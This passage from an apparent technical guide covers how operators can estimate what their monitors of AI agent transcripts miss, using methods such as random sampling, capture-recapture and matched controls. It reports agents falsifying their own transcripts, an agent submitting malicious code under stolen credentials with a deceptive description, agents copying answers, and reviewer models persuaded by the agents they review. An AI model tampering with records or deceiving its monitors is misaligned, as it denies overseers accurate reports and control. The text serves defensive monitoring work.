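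OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts that it had selected with a simple search for the board's address. Some were already in the first set. This time the investigators took 100 random messages and traced 93 to the exact actions that wrote them. They matched six more to an agent in the set and found no author for the last one. They concluded that agents in the set wrote well over 95 per cent of the messages. One failure in 100 is also compatible with those agents having written only about 95 per cent, but that would hardly change the main findings.

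The check worked because the message board was a record separate from the transcripts. Most operators have a similar record, such as a payment database or the provider's bill. If the bill lists 10,000 calls and the logs hold 9,400 spans for model calls, 600 calls are missing from the logs. This kind of check can't find activity missing from both records. The agents in this case also used other channels, which the investigators believe carried a small minority of the communication.

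Records can also be false. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, in what appeared to be small tests. Operators should keep the main log on a system that the agent cannot reach, and compare it with the transcript where the outcome matters.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

An agent's weaknesses may also affect the checks it writes. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), coding agents improved programs until they scored highly and wrote checks to detect when those programs failed. The checks missed at least half of the failures in four of five domains. In three of the domains, a simple rule that looked only at the outcome missed 7 to 9 per cent, so most failures there were easy to detect from other evidence.

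The Hugging Face investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although the same model ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent under review, much as Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded Anthropic's monitor. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its reviews but doubted that they would have noticed.

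Adding more reviewers may not help. Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that if all reviewers depend on the same representation of an item, their error rate has a floor that adding reviewers can't lower. Suppose every reviewer sees a set of episodes as "a routine look at the project's history", but the agent was copying the answer in 30 per cent of them. Passing the whole set would be wrong for 30 per cent of the episodes, and flagging it would be wrong for 70 per cent. Two hundred reviewers would agree with one another and still make at least 30 errors in every 100 episodes.

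An operator therefore can't detect the problem from the agreement, but can reduce it by combining detectors that use different evidence, such as a rule on the final database state, a text reviewer from another developer and a probe. Estimating how much all the detectors miss still requires trustworthy judgements of cases that none of them flagged.

### Reading a random sample of unflagged calls

The simplest way to estimate what the search missed is to have people read a random sample of unflagged calls. If they read n calls and find nothing relevant, they can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 3/n of all unflagged calls are relevant. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a sample of 3,000 calls, the limit is 0.1 per cent, so a set of 10 million unflagged calls could still contain about 10,000 relevant ones.

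In the earlier example, 100 of the 10 million calls were relevant, and the probe flagged 90 of them. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged calls would almost certainly contain none of the other ten, but the operator could conclude only that the probe had found between 1 and 100 per cent of the relevant calls. To show that the probe missed no more than 100, the reviewer would have to read about 300,000 unflagged calls, which is more than their whole workload in that example. When relevant calls are very rare, random sampling can rule out a large number of missed calls but can't establish high recall.

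Readers' mistakes weaken the result further. If readers recognise only 80 per cent of relevant calls, the upper limit rises from 0.1 to 0.125 per cent. The sampled unit also has to be large enough to contain the cause. Someone who reads 3,000 separate calls will not notice goal drift, and even reading whole episodes may not show that a message from another agent caused the problem.

The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on recall. The coffee-ordering gate caught none of 23 confirmed defects, so its recall for such defects is probably below 3/23, or 13 per cent.

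When an operator knows a detector's recall r and false-alarm rate f, it can correct the share of calls that the detector flags, a:

true share = (a − f) / (r − f).

If a gate with a recall of 22 per cent and no false alarms flags 2 per cent of conversations, the true share is about 9 per cent. Zhang and colleagues point out that this calculation fails when the gate flags nothing, because the estimate is then zero whatever the recall. It is also useless for very rare events. With 100 relevant calls in 10 million and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, an error of one-thousandth of a percentage point in that rate would double the estimate or reduce it to about zero.

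### Comparing what two detectors find

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Operators can apply the same method, capture–recapture, to two detectors. Suppose one finds 40 relevant calls, the other finds 50, and 20 are in both sets. The second detector found half of what the first found. If the two are independent, it also found half of all relevant calls, so there are about 100:

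40 × 50 / 20 = 100.

Together the detectors found 70, so they missed an estimated 30. Because these counts are small, chance alone could move the estimate by about 20 in either direction.

If the detectors tend to catch the same cases, the true number is higher. Suppose there are another 100 relevant calls of a kind that neither detector can recognise. The counts would still be 40, 50 and 20, and the estimate would still be 100, but the true number would be 200. Chang and Zhang show what can be concluded anyway. When a case found by one detector is at least as likely as other cases to be found by the other, the number found by both multiplied by the number found by neither is at least as large as the product of the two numbers found by only one. Here that means

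20 × missed ≥ 20 × 30,

so at least 30 are missing and the two detectors' combined recall is at most 70 per cent. Two detectors that specialise in different kinds of case break this assumption. Their small overlap can make the estimate too high, so Chang and Zhang advise applying the method separately within each kind.

The counts must include only confirmed cases, since false alarms rarely overlap and would raise the estimate. The detectors must also run on the same calls. A cascade doesn't meet this requirement, because its second detector runs only on the calls the first one flagged.

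Chang and Zhang also prove a limit that helps an operator decide whether to add a detector. If the detectors are interchangeable, one more adds on average no more than the number of cases found by exactly one detector, divided by the number of detectors, which in the example is 50 / 2 = 25. A detector of a different kind might add more. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares nine lists of research papers selected by people or language models for a literature review. Of 316 papers confirmed as suitable, seven appeared on only one list, and in each case that list came from a person or a team of people. The study notes that its data cannot be used to count papers that every initial screening missed.

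### Planting known faults

An operator can measure recall by inserting faults and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 45 of 50, its recall on such faults is about 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 79 to 96 per cent.

Recall measured on planted faults applies only to similar faults. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), the software removed tools that an agent needed, and a detector found all 50 runs that had still reached the right answer by a faulty process. But the detector's rules checked for exactly those tools, so the paper describes its recall as "by construction". Injected failures may also be easier to find than natural ones, as with the benchmarks for failure attribution.

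More informative tests use faults planted by people who don't know how the detector works, or real cases found some other way, such as through a customer's complaint. Planted faults should go through every stage of the search. For example, triage might find 90 per cent of them, step selection might shortlist the right step in 78 per cent of cases, and context attribution might find the right passage in 60 per cent. If the errors are independent, only about 42 per cent of the faults would reach the last stage with the right step and passage identified.

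### Reading some groups more closely than others

In a uniform sample, most of the calls an operator reads are almost certainly irrelevant. The operator can instead read a larger share of the more suspicious calls and correct for this afterwards by counting each case found as 1 divided by its group's sampling rate. The table shows an invented example with a million transcripts.

| Group | Transcripts | Share read | Cases found | Each counts as | Estimated cases |
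|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | All | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Just below the threshold | 90,000 | 1 in 10 | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| All others | 900,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The estimated total is 520, so the detector's recall is about 300/520, or 58 per cent. About a fifth of that total comes from the one relevant transcript that readers found in the last group. If they had found none there, the estimate would be 420, and if they had found two, it would be 620. Reading more of that group would improve the estimate most, even though almost everything in it is irrelevant.

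The method requires every transcript to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. That excludes searches in which an AI agent decides where to look, as in Anthropic's first scan, because the agent's chance of opening any given transcript is unknown. Such a search can still find cases quickly, but operators need a separate random sample to estimate what it missed. Vaid's study did something similar on a smaller scale, using a detector to flag possible cheats and having readers who did not know the experimental conditions check every flagged submission and a random tenth of the rest.

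### Matched controls

Estimates of missed cases also matter for the last stage, because an analyst who traces only flagged calls may mistake an ordinary part of the model's processing for the cause of the problem. Suppose the CarMax agent makes up a page element in 50 of 1,000 calls, and a "search" feature is active in 45 of those 50 calls but also in 760 of the 950 valid ones. The mistake then occurs in 5.6 per cent of calls with the feature and 2.6 per cent of calls without it. The feature may play some part, but an analyst who looked only at the 50 mistaken calls would probably overestimate its role.

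The way calls are selected can guarantee what an analyst finds in them. If triage picked the calls because a "secrecy" feature was active, the analyst will find that feature in all of them, whether or not it influenced the agent's behaviour.

The remedy is to compare each flagged call with an unflagged one that is similar in everything except the behaviour. For the CarMax agent, that would mean the same kind of page and prompt format, and a similar number of listed actions and position in the episode. The analyst should apply the same tools to both groups, preferably without knowing which is which. Matching on too much can hide a real cause. For example, if a feature causes the mistake by making the model write a certain sentence, comparing only calls that contain the sentence would remove most of the difference between the groups.

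A difference between the groups is still only a correlation. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that read activations help to identify causes. An automated system found unexpected behaviour in transcripts, edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour occurred in 30 new responses. A second model then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some versions could use an activation-reading tool, such as a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, but none predicted better than the version that only read the transcript.

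The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were usually visible in the transcript already, but almost never the connection between them. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools may be more useful for intentions that a model doesn't write down. Karvonen and colleagues still recommend treating causal claims based on such readings as only suggestive, and testing them with experiments where possible. A claimed circuit can be tested by suppressing it in flagged calls to see whether the behaviour stops, and activating it in matched controls to see whether the behaviour appears.

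### Searching backwards from one explained call

After explaining one call, an analyst can look for similar ones by turning the feature or direction that mattered into a detector and running it over every recorded call. This reverse search can find cases that triage missed, because it doesn't depend on an error message, a low score or suspicious wording.

The analyst first checks the feature against matched controls, then sets a threshold to fit the review budget, as in triage. They then score all calls, read the highest-scoring ones and repeat the intervention on a few of them. Anthropic did part of this in its search of the Mythos Preview transcripts, since some of the features it used came from studying individual transcripts.

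The main obstacle is that the stored text has to go through the model again, as it does for any probe built after the event. For 10 million calls averaging 5,000 tokens, the model would have to reprocess 50 billion tokens. An operator could avoid this by recording, during each call, which features are active at the last input token. If about 235 features are active, as in Haiku's transcoder, and each feature's ID number and strength together take six bytes, the records take 1.4 kilobytes per call, or 14 gigabytes for 10 million calls. A search of those records would miss any feature that is active only at other tokens.

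Even with the activations, a reverse search finds only calls in which the same mechanism leaves the same sign. It can fail in several ways:

- The direction may stop working when the prompt's format changes, as it largely did for the made-up page elements, or when the operator moves to a new version of the model.
- The model may produce the same behaviour by another route, as Haiku had both a two-step route and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".
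- A feature for a concept such as bypassing security may be active whenever the model reads about it. If this happens in one harmless call in 1,000, it produces 10,000 false alarms in 10 million calls.
- If the original graph's error terms hid the important computation, or the cause was spread over several calls or agents, there may be no single feature to search for.

A reverse search also tends to find the same kind of case as the triage that supplied its starting point. Suppose triage found 90 of 100 relevant calls, and the new detector finds 50, of which 47 are already known. The detector has recovered three of the ten missed calls, so seven remain, but an estimate based on the overlap between the two methods would be about three.

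The Hugging Face investigators did a reverse search on text. Their early sweeps for deception missed the altered records. After coming across examples in follow-up work, they wrote a new sweep for this behaviour, ran it over all the transcripts and found at least 96 affected. It still missed several cases, including one involving the agent that had founded the message board. Known cases like these are worth keeping as a test set for each new detector before anyone relies on it.
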